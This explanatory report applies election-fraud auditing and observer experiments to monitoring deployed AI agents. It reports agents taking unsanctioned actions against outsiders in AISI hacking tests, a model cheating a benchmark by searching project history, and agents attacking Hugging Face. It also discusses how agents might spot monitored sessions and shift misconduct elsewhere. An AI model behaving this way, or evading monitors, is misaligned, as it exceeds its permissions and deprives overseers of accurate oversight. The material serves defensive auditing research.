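Computer security specialists have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting about ten records. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector never missed a break-in. Axelsson expected that staff would start to ignore the alarms. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

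*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calculates the same effect for a detector tested on agents. The detector looks for sessions in which an agent fails its task without an error message. It learns from successful sessions what the numbers inside the model normally look like just before an action, and scores each new session by its most unusual step. In 660 simulated customer-service sessions, it scored a failed session higher than a successful one about 79% of the time. Assuming that longer sessions were more likely to have failed was right 64% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful sessions, a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of sessions failed, but only 6% if 1% did.

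Naagarajan and Streif conclude that people should use such a detector to choose which sessions to read first, not to replace their judgement. It can prioritise sessions well even if most alarms are false. In the example with 1,010 alarms, a flagged session has about a 1 in 100 chance of containing a violation, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a session drawn at random.

A second check can shorten the list. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 109 sessions to read, 9 of them with violations. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes. Two monitors that read the same transcript may flag the same strange but harmless sessions. Grouping similar alarms also saves time. If 600 of them come from one nightly backup job, a reviewer can read a few and set the rest aside, but may then miss a night when an agent misused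 the job.

### When normal behaviour changes

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for studying agent logs, defines anomaly detection as identifying departures from normal or expected behaviour. Normal behaviour for a fleet of agents can change overnight when the company installs a new model, whereas an electorate rarely changes that much between elections. The new model may take more steps or rely on different tools, and a comparison with last month's sessions will then show widespread differences, most of them harmless.

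Naagarajan and Streif found that their baseline for normal sessions stopped being valid when the agent changed, so each deployment needs its own baseline, and somebody has to keep rechecking it. The accuracy of some detectors also depends on who the agent is talking to. A detector based on the wording of each session ranked a failed session above a successful one 81% of the time when one model played the customer, but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when another did. The detector based on the model's internal numbers was not affected in this way.

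Categories can become outdated too. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts millions of agent steps into categories, and warns that old categories can misrepresent new data. In the simplest version, each new step goes into the nearest existing category, so a new kind of misconduct would be reported under a familiar name.

Before an update, a company can give the old and new models the same tasks. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one way to compare their written answers. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar differences. It discards any group in which less than 65% of the differences point to the same model. The company then knows which changes to expect, and people can decide whether they are acceptable before the new model goes into use.

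If the baseline updates itself, for instance because each week is compared with the one before, a gradual change can go unnoticed. If agents skip a required check in 1% of sessions one week, 1.2% the next and 1.4% the week after, no single week will look unusual. Comparing each week with a fixed set of sessions that people have read would reveal the trend.

This kind of search can't find a violation that all agents commit equally often, because subtracting one group's density from another's leaves nothing. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out on Commit0 because it searched the project history more than the other models did. If all 15 models had searched it equally often, the map would have shown no difference. Many companies run most of their agents on the same model, so those agents are likely to share the same faults. Election analysts would have similar trouble detecting software that moved 3% of the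 votes in every precinct.

Comparing the agent with an older model can help, and so can comparing it with the same model on a version of the task in which it has no reason to cheat, as Zhong and colleagues did with ImpossibleBench. Random sampling also works well because it doesn't depend on a difference between groups.

### An alert from outside the transcript

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran hacking exercises with seven models, 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off, because the institute wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The exercise team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had taken action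 against people outside the test. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions had caused harm in the outside world.

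The alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch agents. It didn't depend on what the agents wrote about their work or on anyone having predicted this kind of misconduct. Similarly, Anthropic found out about its unmonitored agents because jobs had disappeared from a computer cluster. Signals like these can also serve as a second check on a monitor's alarms, because a network sensor and a language model are unlikely to make the same mistakes. But they produce false alarms too, since employees and harmless programs sometimes send unusual traffic.

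The network alert came three days after the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and staff found the full set only by going through the transcripts. An agent whose traffic looked ordinary might have triggered no alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that follows each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

Staff could also have found the misconduct by reading a random sample of transcripts, since it occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. A random sample of 31 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, but staff started reading only after the alert.

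## Observers, and misconduct that moves to where nobody is looking

Audits and anomaly searches start from records of what has already happened. Observers are present while people vote and votes are counted, so people may behave better or may misbehave somewhere else instead. If polling stations with observers have less fraud than the others, either effect could be the reason, and only a carefully designed experiment can show which.

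Most observer missions can't measure their effect. One reason, according to *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, is that they don't send observers to randomly chosen places. If they favour polling stations where they expect trouble, those stations may look worse than the rest even when the observers help.

### Moscow in 2011

Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, the economist Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues worked with Citizen Observer, a Russian group that had trained more than 500 volunteers in Moscow. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012), they chose which polling stations to observe by listing those in each district by official number and taking every 25th, which gave 185. The group had enough volunteers for 156 of them, about 5% of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations. Officials did not know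 which stations these were, and the observers found out only at the last possible moment, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*.

The ruling party, United Russia, had a vote share 10.8 percentage points lower at the observed stations than at the others, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. The experiment indicates that the party's real share in the city was at most about 36%, compared with an official 46.5%.

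The gap of almost 11 points is hard to explain by an unlucky selection of stations. Taking every 25th station is not quite a random draw, but the researchers found that stations picked in a similar way had not differed from the rest in the 2007 election. The 29 stations without volunteers may have been unusual.

The observers didn't stop all the fraud. They reported serious violations at 43 stations, and at another 38 they never got a copy of the official count because officials had either thrown them out or refused to hand it over. At the other 75 observed stations, United Russia's results clustered around 25%. The unobserved stations formed two clusters, near 25% and near 55%, and the researchers suggest that the higher one consists of stations with substantial fraud.

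If those 75 stations show the honest vote, the gap grows to 21 points, and the estimated number of false votes rises from 635,000 to 1.09 million. FREE Policy Briefs calls the larger estimate more realistic but less rigorous. The 75 stations were not a random sample, so the party may just have been less popular in those neighbourhoods.

The 10.8 points are therefore a minimum for the fraud at unobserved stations, even if some of it had moved there from the observed ones, since it was still fraud. This comparison can't show whether the observers reduced fraud across the whole city. But so few stations were observed that even complete displacement, spread evenly over the other 3,008, would account for only about half a point of the gap.

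*Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports much smaller effects from another experiment in the same election. The 768 observers, assigned at random to stations in 21 Russian cities, only slightly changed turnout and the ruling party's vote. The small difference between observed and unobserved stations could mean that there was little fraud to prevent at those stations, or that officials committed fraud in front of the observers anyway.

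### Separating deterrence from displacement

Suppose a region has 100 polling stations, and a party's agents normally add 50 false votes at each, or 5,000 in total. Observers go to 50 stations chosen at random. The agents add no false votes at those stations and 100 at each of the other 50. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that each observer prevented 100 false votes, even though the total is still 5,000.

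Researchers can detect this by randomising twice. They first draw lots to decide what share of stations in each region will get observers, with none in some regions. They then draw lots again to choose the stations. This lets them compare unobserved stations in heavily observed regions with unobserved stations in regions with few or no observers. The table continues the example, assuming that no fraud happens in front of an observer.

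| Stations with observers | False votes at each unobserved station, if observers only deter | Region's total | False votes at each unobserved station, if all fraud moves | Region's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 50 | 3,500 | 71 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 2,500 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 50 | 1,000 | 250 | 5,000 |

Unobserved stations could also have fewer than 50 false votes, if the observers make agents nervous throughout the region. This general deterrence can occur alongside displacement, and the two effects can partly cancel out.

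The design needs many regions because the researchers are now comparing regions as well as stations. It also needs a measure of fraud for every station, which the observers' reports can't provide because they cover only the observed stations.

### Two experiments in Ghana

Ichino and Schündeln used this design in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities* to study voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. Ghana had no national identity card system, so registering under false details was fairly easy, and the parties drove busloads of supporters to registration centres. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million in 13 days. Some of the excess came from people who had lost their cards and wrongly registered again, but the excess was large enough to matter in a presidential election decided by fewer than 50,000 votes.

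The researchers sorted 39 constituencies into groups of three with similar results in the previous parliamentary election, and picked one from each group at random to receive observers. Within those 13 constituencies, they randomly selected about a quarter of the electoral areas, 77 in all. For every area, they measured how much the register had grown since 2004, which was 26% on average. The table gives their estimates of the difference in growth from areas in constituencies without observers.

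| Electoral area | Growth of the register, compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, with one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

An observer in one area raised registration in an unobserved area nearby by about 2.7 points. Ichino and Schündeln conclude that party agents who found an observer at one centre took some of their supporters to another close by. They considered whether observers might instead have made election officials stricter, but in a later survey, similar shares of officials said registrants had been asked for identification (60% in areas that had reportedly had an observer and 56% in other areas).

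The observers still reduced registration overall, by an estimated 4,600 people across the 13 constituencies. The general deterrent effect of 4.1 points is less certain than the displacement, because an estimate that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if there were no effect. When the researchers left neighbouring areas out of the calculation, they could not detect any effect of the observers.

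*Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017) studied polling day itself at Ghana's next election, in 2012. Hanson summarises the design in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*. The researchers randomly assigned constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of their polling stations, then randomly selected the stations. They looked for stations with more votes than registered voters, or more ballots in the box than people who had voted. Officials count the ballots in public at every station, so the researchers could check for both problems even where there was no observer.

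Observed stations were about 60% less likely to have fraud. Where observers were numerous, excess votes at the unobserved stations rose by 13% on average. In constituencies that one party dominated, a lot of fraud moved to unobserved stations, while in competitive ones even the unobserved stations had less fraud. Asunka and colleagues argue that moving fraud takes a strong local organisation, which parties have in their strongholds. Violence takes less organisation, and it did move in competitive constituencies.

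Every constituency in this experiment had observers at 30% or more of its stations. The results therefore show the effect of adding more observers, but not what would have happened without any.

### A warning letter in Afghanistan

Observers don't have to be present while votes are counted or added up. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, staff counted the votes at each polling centre and posted the results there. Officials elsewhere then took about a month to add up the results, which gave them time to change some. *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (Callen and Long, 2015) tested whether a warning would deter them from doing so.

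On election day, field workers delivered a letter to the managers of 238 polling centres, drawn at random from 471. The letter announced that researchers would photograph the results sheets the next day and compare them with the final figures. The field workers then took cameras to all 471 centres, including the 233 whose managers had not received the letter.

The photographed and final counts should have been identical, but they differed at 78% of the locations where the researchers could compare them. The letters seem to have reduced misconduct. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 18.9% of the centres without a letter and 8.1% of those with one. The best-connected candidate in each province also received about a quarter fewer votes at centres with a letter.

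The most direct measure of tampering is the weakest evidence. Many results sheets were missing, so the researchers photographed only about 15% of the sheets at centres without a letter and 20% at centres with one. The letter affected which sheets were available, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, and Callen and Long therefore calculated a range. For candidates linked to the provincial official in charge of adding up the votes, the letter reduced tampering by 9 to 17 votes per candidate at each polling location, from an average of 17. This range does not allow for chance, and when chance is included, the true effect could be zero.

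Unlike in Ghana, misconduct also fell at neighbouring centres. Being within a kilometre of a centre that received a letter was associated with about seven fewer votes for the best-connected candidate. Callen and Long describe their tests of such effects as speculative, but the contrast has a plausible explanation. A party agent in Ghana could see whether a registration centre had an observer, whereas an Afghan manager who heard about the letters had no way to know that his own centre was safe.

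The cheating may still have changed form. The American Prospect quotes a Slate report that candidates turned to other methods once this one became harder. A study that counts only one kind of fraud will miss such a shift, even if it randomises the places well.

### Parallel vote tabulation

Observers can also check the announced result with a parallel vote tabulation. They go to a random sample of polling stations, wait for the count and report the figures to their own headquarters, which uses them to estimate the overall result. Observer groups have done this since the 1980s.

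The precision of the estimate depends on how many stations are sampled and how much they differ from one another. If a candidate's share typically varies by 15 points between stations of similar size, the estimate from *n* random stations has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 15/√*n* points. That is 1.8 points for 269 stations and 0.9 for 1,000.

In Russia's presidential election of March 2012, observers obtained signed copies of the counts from 269 polling stations in St Petersburg, about 12% of the city's total. According to FREE Policy Briefs, Vladimir Putin received about 50% of the vote in these counts, compared with 65% in the official result. The sample was not quite random, but that could hardly explain a 15-point gap. In Moscow, where there had been large protests over the previous December's election, independent counts almost matched the official result.

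Such a gap can arise in two ways. Officials may have changed the figures after the polling stations sent them in, as the analysts concluded had happened in St Petersburg. Or there may have been more cheating at the stations without observers, as in Moscow three months earlier. Finding out which happened requires comparing each station's own count with the official figure for that station. The Afghan photographs made this possible, and Venezuela's tally sheets would have too if the electoral council had published results for each voting machine.

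A parallel tabulation can't detect anything that happened before the count. If a party drives people to several polling stations to vote at each one, the observers' count will include the extra votes.

An auditor could check a company's figures on its AI agents in the same way. Suppose the company reports that its monitors flagged 400 sessions in October. The auditor picks a random sample of deployments, collects the monitors' verdicts directly from each, and estimates the total number of flagged sessions. If the estimate is 4,000, most of the flags were lost between the monitors and the report. Violations the monitors never flagged would be missing from both figures.

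### A randomised experiment with agents

A company could also run the Ghanaian experiment on its agents, with departments in place of constituencies and deployments in place of polling stations. It might go like this:

1. The company draws lots to decide whether each department will have visible monitoring in none, 30% or 80% of its deployments.
2. It draws the deployments. In those, the agents' standing instructions state that a monitor reads every session, and the employees who use them see the same notice.
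3. It changes nothing else. Every deployment keeps its usual logs, safety blocks and background monitoring, so that nobody loses protection because of the experiment.
4. At the end of the month, an auditor draws random sessions from all the deployments and removes the notice from the copies. People then judge them without knowing which group they came from.
5. The auditor compares monitored and unmonitored deployments within each department, and then compares the unmonitored deployments across departments.

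The fourth step gives the auditor the same measure for every deployment. The auditor couldn't use the visible monitor's flags for this comparison because the unmonitored deployments don't have any.

The review would be laborious but feasible for common violations. Suppose 2% of unmonitored sessions and 1% of monitored ones contain a violation. Reviewers would have to read about 2,300 sessions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Displacement takes more work to detect. If half of a department's sessions are monitored and every prevented violation moves to the other half, the violation rate in the unmonitored half rises from 2% to 3%. Distinguishing this from the 2% rate in departments without visible monitoring takes about 3,800 sessions from each group. Reading them all at fifteen minutes each would take one person roughly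 a year. Sessions from the same department tend to resemble each other, so reviewers would need more sessions than these estimates suggest.

Violations that occur once in 100,000 sessions are too rare for this experiment. The company would have to study a more common kind of misconduct and hope that the rare, serious kind responds to monitoring in the same way.

If any company has run such an experiment on working agents, the results are not well known. The election studies can't replace one, because they measured how political parties respond to observers, and agents may respond differently.

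### What displacement would require

To move its fraud away from observers, a party has to know where they are, benefit from votes at any polling station, and have people who can travel. An AI agent would similarly need to know where it is monitored, have a goal it can pursue elsewhere, and be able to act there.

To confine its misconduct to unmonitored sessions, an agent would first have to tell them apart from monitored ones. A notice about monitoring in its instructions makes this easy, and without one it might still guess. Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models misbehaved less when they thought someone was testing them.

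That alone would not cause displacement. If an agent skips a required test only when no monitor is watching, monitored sessions will look better, but unmonitored sessions will be no worse than before. For the violation to move, the agent must have a goal it can still achieve elsewhere and a way to achieve it, such as starting another agent, leaving a message or scheduling a script for later. Most sessions probably don't meet these conditions. An agent repairing a sales report, for example, gains nothing if another agent skips a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a goal and a way to communicate, so displacement is at least possible in such a group.

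People can move work much more easily. Suppose an engineer finds that the monitored coding tool is slow and often blocks harmless commands, so she switches to an unmonitored one that does the same job. Any violations her agents commit will now go unobserved, even though she isn't trying to hide anything. People can usually find a place with less monitoring, since even Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of activity and a tiny fraction of others.

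The experiment above can't separate these explanations, because the agents and the employees see the same notice. The company can separate them by notifying only the agent in some deployments, only the employees in others, and both or neither in the rest. If notifying only the agent reduces violations, the agents are responding to the notice. If notifying only the employees makes work disappear from the monitored tools and appear in others, people are moving it. The separation won't be perfect, since an agent may mention its instructions to the user, or an employee may mention the monitor to the agent.

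To notice work moving from one place to another, the auditor needs to know how much is done in each. The auditor can estimate this with help from the billing meter and the network gateway's logs. If an employee's use of the monitored tool halves while their use of an unmonitored one doubles, the auditor should read sessions from both.

A company can also test the agent's response without involving employees, by giving it the same tasks with and without the notice. This is quick and keeps the work identical, which no election researcher can do. However, an agent that recognises an artificial task may behave well in both versions, and the company would wrongly conclude that the notice has no effect.

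The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If employees are avoiding a clumsy monitor, the company can make it faster, reduce its false alarms and extend it to the tools they switched to. If agents behave well only when they see a notice, the company could put the notice everywhere, but that works only if agents believe it. It is safer to leave both agents and employees unsure which sessions people will read, as the Afghan managers without letters were unsure about the cameras. The company can do this by drawing the sample after the sessions have ended.

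## Auditing a deployment that never ends

Election officials audit a fixed set of ballots, since voting has closed before they draw their sample. Deployed AI agents keep starting new sessions while reviewers are still reading old ones. In any week, the company may also replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect a new tool. An auditor can divide the sessions into periods and audit each one, or use a test that stays valid for as long as it runs.

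### Sealed periods

The audit of October's sessions described earlier relied on the company closing the list of sessions before the auditor drew the sample. The auditor can audit November's sessions the same way, and the risk limit holds for each month as it does for each election.

Some sessions will still be running when the list closes. If the company assigned each session to the month it ended, an agent could put off its audit by never finishing. It is safer to split a running session at the deadline and let the reviewer of the second part read the first part too.

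Shorter audit periods take more work in total, because a short period needs about as many reviews as a long one. With the stake of 0.5 used earlier, each audit of the claim "fewer than 1%" takes at least 601 reviews, or about four weeks of one person's time. Monthly audits would keep one person busy, weekly audits four people, and daily audits about 26.

A long audit period can hide a short run of violations. If a quarter of the sessions on one day contained a violation and no other day had any, the rate for a 30-day month would be about 0.8%, and the auditor would correctly confirm the claim. A faulty model introduced on 28 October could escape notice in the same way, so the company should end a period early whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

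### What a year of audits gets wrong

Suppose the claim is false every week of the year. With a 5% risk limit, the 52 weekly audits would wrongly confirm it 2.6 times on average, and the chance of at least one wrong confirmation would be 93%.

These figures are for the worst case, a true violation rate of exactly 1%. If the rate were 2%, an audit with a stake of 0.5 would confirm the claim less than once in 10,000 tries. Weeks in which the claim is true add nothing to the total, since nobody can wrongly confirm a true claim.

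Whether 2.6 errors matter depends on how the company uses the results. Each week's certificate, the auditor's statement that the claim held that week, is as reliable as a single election audit. But a company that announces "we passed every week this year" is making one claim about 52 weeks, so the 5% risk of error has to cover all of them together.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, divide the allowed error among rounds in this way for programs that rewrite themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited versions of itself, and a test on randomly ordered tasks decides whether any is good enough to replace the current one. If the error limits for all rounds add up to at most 5%, the chance of even one wrong verdict across all rounds is at most 5%. In six recorded runs, their method decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4%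 of the scores.

An auditor who knows there will be 52 audits can give each one an equal share of the 5% limit. If nobody knows when the deployment will end, the auditor can give week *k* a limit of 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), because these weekly limits never add up to more than 5%. The table shows the effect on the weekly audit, again with a stake of 0.5 and no violations found.

| Weekly audit | Risk limit | Score needed | Clean reviews needed |
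|---|---|---|---|
| Full 5% every week | 5% | 20 | 601 |
| Equal shares for one year | 0.096% | 1,040 | 1,393 |
| Shrinking shares, week 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 740 |
| Shrinking shares, week 52 | 0.0018% | 55,120 | 2,189 |
| Shrinking shares, week 520 | 0.00002% | 5.4 million | 3,109 |

A limit 52 times as strict requires only 2.3 times as many reviews, because every clean session multiplies the score. Even after ten years, the weekly audit would need only about five times as many reviews as an audit that used the full 5%.

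### Confidence sequences

Instead of confirming or not confirming a claim, an auditor can publish the running estimate described earlier. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call it a confidence sequence, which is a series of ranges *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃ and so on, such that

P(*μ* is in *Cₜ* for every *t*) ≥ 95%

where *μ* is the true average. The 95% covers the whole series at once, whereas an ordinary confidence interval's 95% covers only one sample size, chosen beforehand. The auditor can therefore keep using the lowest upper limit found so far.

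The guarantee assumes that *μ* stays the same, as it does for a sealed list of sessions. In a live stream the violation rate can change, and a long clean history will then hide it. Suppose people review 100 random sessions a week and find no violations for 40 weeks. An update then raises the violation rate to 5%, and they find 20 violations in the next four weeks. The overall rate in the sample is 20 in 4,400, or 0.45%. The claim that fewer than 1% of all sessions so far contained a violation may well be true, but it is useless to someone deciding whether to leave the agents running.

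### Alarms that run continuously

To detect such a change, the auditor can reverse the bet so that the score grows when reviewers find violations. A high score is then evidence that the rate has risen above 1%. With a stake of 4, each clean session multiplies the score by 0.96 and each violation multiplies it by 4.96.

A single gambler who started betting 40 weeks ago would be no help. After 4,000 clean sessions the gambler's money would have shrunk almost to nothing, and at the new rate of 5% it would take about another 4,000 sessions just to win it back. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which dates from the 1960s, solves this by adding a new gambler with 1 unit of money before every session and tracking the total:

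*Mₜ* = (1 + *Mₜ₋₁*) × (1 + *λrₜ*)

Here *λ* is the stake and *rₜ* is the result of the bet, in this example 0.99 for a violation and −0.01 for a clean session. During a long clean run the total settles at 24, so more clean sessions don't lower it further or delay a later alarm.

The auditor chooses the total that triggers the alarm. While the rate is 1% or lower, no gambler has an advantage, so the total after *t* sessions averages at most the *t* units the gamblers brought. With the alarm set at 5,200, false alarms therefore occur on average at most once every 5,200 sessions, or once a year at 100 reviews a week. If the rate then jumped to 5%, with a violation in every 20th session, the alarm would go off at the sixth violation, after 120 sessions.

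This is a weaker guarantee than a risk limit. An alarm that runs forever will eventually go off by mistake, and the company can only choose how often. A threshold of 20, which is right for a 5% risk limit, would permit a false alarm every 20 sessions.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to changes that nobody has defined in advance. Before each new text arrives, a program generates a hypothesis about how the stream may have changed and turns it into a score, such as how often the writer sounds unsure. The result of the bet is the new text's score minus the average score in a calibration set, a sample collected before monitoring began. The program may revise its hypothesis after every text, provided it never uses the calibration set to choose one.

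The tests used three real collections of text and images, including data from a hospital's AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes. Programs that kept revising their guess detected changes sooner than programs with a fixed guess, at the same rate of false alarms. When the change was narrow and easy to describe, the fastest method used a language model to propose what to look for.

The guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, although 30 examples were enough in the paper's experiments. It also assumes that observations are independent, but agent sessions often come in batches from the same job. The alarm detects any difference from the calibration set, so a new group of customers could trigger it as easily as a new kind of misconduct.

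### Alarms during a session

All of these methods work only after a session has finished. A company that wants to stop an agent partway through has to decide after every action whether to let it continue. Many companies already have a verifier, a program that scores each step by how likely the session is to end well, and these scores could help with that decision.

Stopping every session with a low score can stop many that would have succeeded, even if the scores are accurate. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of sessions a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. A company that stopped all sessions scoring below 1% would stop about half of those that were going to succeed.

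Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn a verifier's scores into an alarm with a limit on false alarms. Their method needs a few hundred finished sessions with known outcomes, and works in three steps:

1. From some of those sessions, it learns how much more often each sequence of scores occurs in sessions that fail than in sessions that succeed. This ratio is the evidence against a session, and it changes after every action.
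2. For each successful session in the rest, it records the highest ratio the session ever reached.
3. It sets the alarm high enough that few successful sessions would ever have triggered it, with a safety margin for the small sample.

The limit covers the whole session, however many actions it contains. The researchers tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents with tools and one reasoning model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful sessions. E-valuator caught 78% of the failures and wrongly flagged 31% of the successes. Using the verifier's raw scores instead caught 84% of the failures but wrongly flagged 60% of the successes. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping the flagged attempts early saved 16% of the tokens, but the share of problems solved fell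 from 57% to 49%.

A 40% false alarm rate would be intolerable in a large fleet, and lower rates need far more data. With the settings in the paper, the method needs at least 116 successful sessions to limit false alarms to 5%, and about 10,200 to limit them to 0.1%. The failures in these experiments were wrong answers, and although Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using the method to detect harmful behaviour early, they did not test that use.

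Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether a monitor needs to be this complex. Theirs raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold, which they set using labelled examples. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful conversations. The simple monitor kept false alarms within the limit and caught about as many failures as the version of E-valuator that also reliably stayed within it. It also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a mathematics solution.

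Sadhuka and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about a very similar fixed threshold, which caught only 36% of the failures on HotpotQA. The studies used different verifiers, which may explain much of the disagreement. They also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues measured it only on the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious ones can look fast.

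The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful text in one collection with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in the other with a general-purpose verifier. Replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words takes almost no extra compute, but at a false alarm rate of about 30%, it reduced the share of wrong mathematics solutions caught from over 90% to around 50%.

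A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every failure, so limiting false alarms does not limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues show that a company can instead set the threshold to limit misses, which raises the false alarm rate. Keeping misses below 1% on average requires at least 99 labelled examples of failures. For rare violations, the company would have to rely on planted cases, which may not resemble real ones.

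### Letting the auditor choose the cases

Random sampling is slow to find a fault that affects only one kind of work. An experienced auditor would rather follow hunches, reading a few payment sessions, then more if something looks wrong. Ordinary statistical methods don't work here, because the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next cases and decide when to stop.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, who include several of the researchers behind the alarm for text, found a way to draw valid conclusions anyway. They set up two opposed hypotheses about an AI system:

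- **The model's hypothesis** is that the system has no weak spot. Every group of cases that makes up at least a share *ε* of the work, such as 5%, meets a minimum standard *q*, such as 85% correct answers.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor will find a weak spot. Within a budget of *m* cases, the auditor's way of choosing will settle on groups that fall below *q*, and will stay on such groups from then on.

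The auditor names a group, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system will do worse than the standard *q*. If every group meets the standard, the auditor has no advantage whichever group they pick, so they can choose groups freely and stop at any time. A score of 20 shows, with a 5% error limit, that at least one group falls below the standard.

For example, suppose the standard is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in one group is only 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If accuracy really is 60%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 17 cases.

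The auditor is free to choose groups but not individual cases. An auditor who picked out questions that looked hard would not learn the accuracy of any group, and the bet would no longer be fair.

To pass the system, the auditor needs evidence against their own hypothesis. They can't start gathering it until the budget is used up, because an auditor who has found nothing after 30 cases might still find a weak spot at case 35. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case *m*, no valid test can do better than declaring a pass at random 5% of the time. From case *m* onwards, a second score grows with each right answer, and the system passes if that score reaches 20.

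The first experiment simulated a system that answered 448 graduate-level science questions and was weak in chemistry. It used a standard of 85%, a budget of 40 cases and a maximum of 250. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor that had to learn where to look needed more, but did much better than one that spread its cases evenly over all subjects.

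The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The automated auditor was not told the categories, yet it concentrated on those where agreement was low. It reached a verdict sooner than every auditor with a fixed plan except one that knew in advance which categories those were.

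Passing such an audit is evidence only that this auditor's way of choosing cases did not settle on a weak spot. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had one. Their verdicts were correct about the auditor, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the system was sound. A pass shows that there is no weak spot only if the auditor is certain to find any that exists, given enough cases, and even then only in the limit of a very large budget. Stronger auditors took longer to pass a sound system because they kept finding the groups where it did worst.

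A company that hires its own auditor has the same incentive, since it can pass sooner by choosing one who checks cases unlikely to reveal problems. So it should publish how the auditor chose the cases along with the verdict.

The method could work well for agents when violations are concentrated in a common type of task. If 5% of payment sessions contained a violation and the standard allowed 1%, an auditor who suspected payments could typically prove that they failed the standard with about 73 sessions. The method can't find a violation that happens once in 100,000 sessions, because no group that makes up 5% of the work would fail the standard.

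### When a certificate expires

A certificate for October is not evidence about November, just as Colorado's 2026 audit is not evidence about the state's 2028 election. The auditor drew the sample from October's list, so no November session could have been selected, and the 5% risk limit does not apply to any of them. People may reasonably expect November to resemble October if nothing has changed, but that expectation comes from their knowledge of the deployment, not from the audit.

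*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) shows why it can be hard to estimate a new agent's performance from an older version's logs. The usual method gives extra weight to situations that the new agent meets more often. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the old agent's actions and 10% of the new one's, each old record of it has to count 100 times, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. If the old agent never met the situation, there are no records to reweight. The paper calls these gaps audit blind spots, and collecting more logs from the old agent can't fill them.

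Suppose a company lets its agents send payments for the first time. Ten million earlier sessions contain no evidence about how the agents will use that permission. Li and colleagues propose running a limited number of trials in the situations that the old logs cover worst. This method improved the estimates in two simple simulated environments and with real driving data, but they did not test it on agents built from language models.

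Some events only make a certificate unreliable about the present, while others also undermine its conclusion about the past. The table shows one reasonable way for a company to write this distinction into its rules.

| Event | Conclusion about the audited period | Use as a guide to current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tool or permission | Stands | Void |
| New kinds of users or tasks | Stands | Void for the new work |
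| New monitor or filters | Stands | Void if the claim relied on the monitor's verdicts |
| A continuous alarm goes off | Stands | Suspended until people have read a new sample |
| Someone discovers missing or altered sessions | Void until the auditor recalculates | Void |
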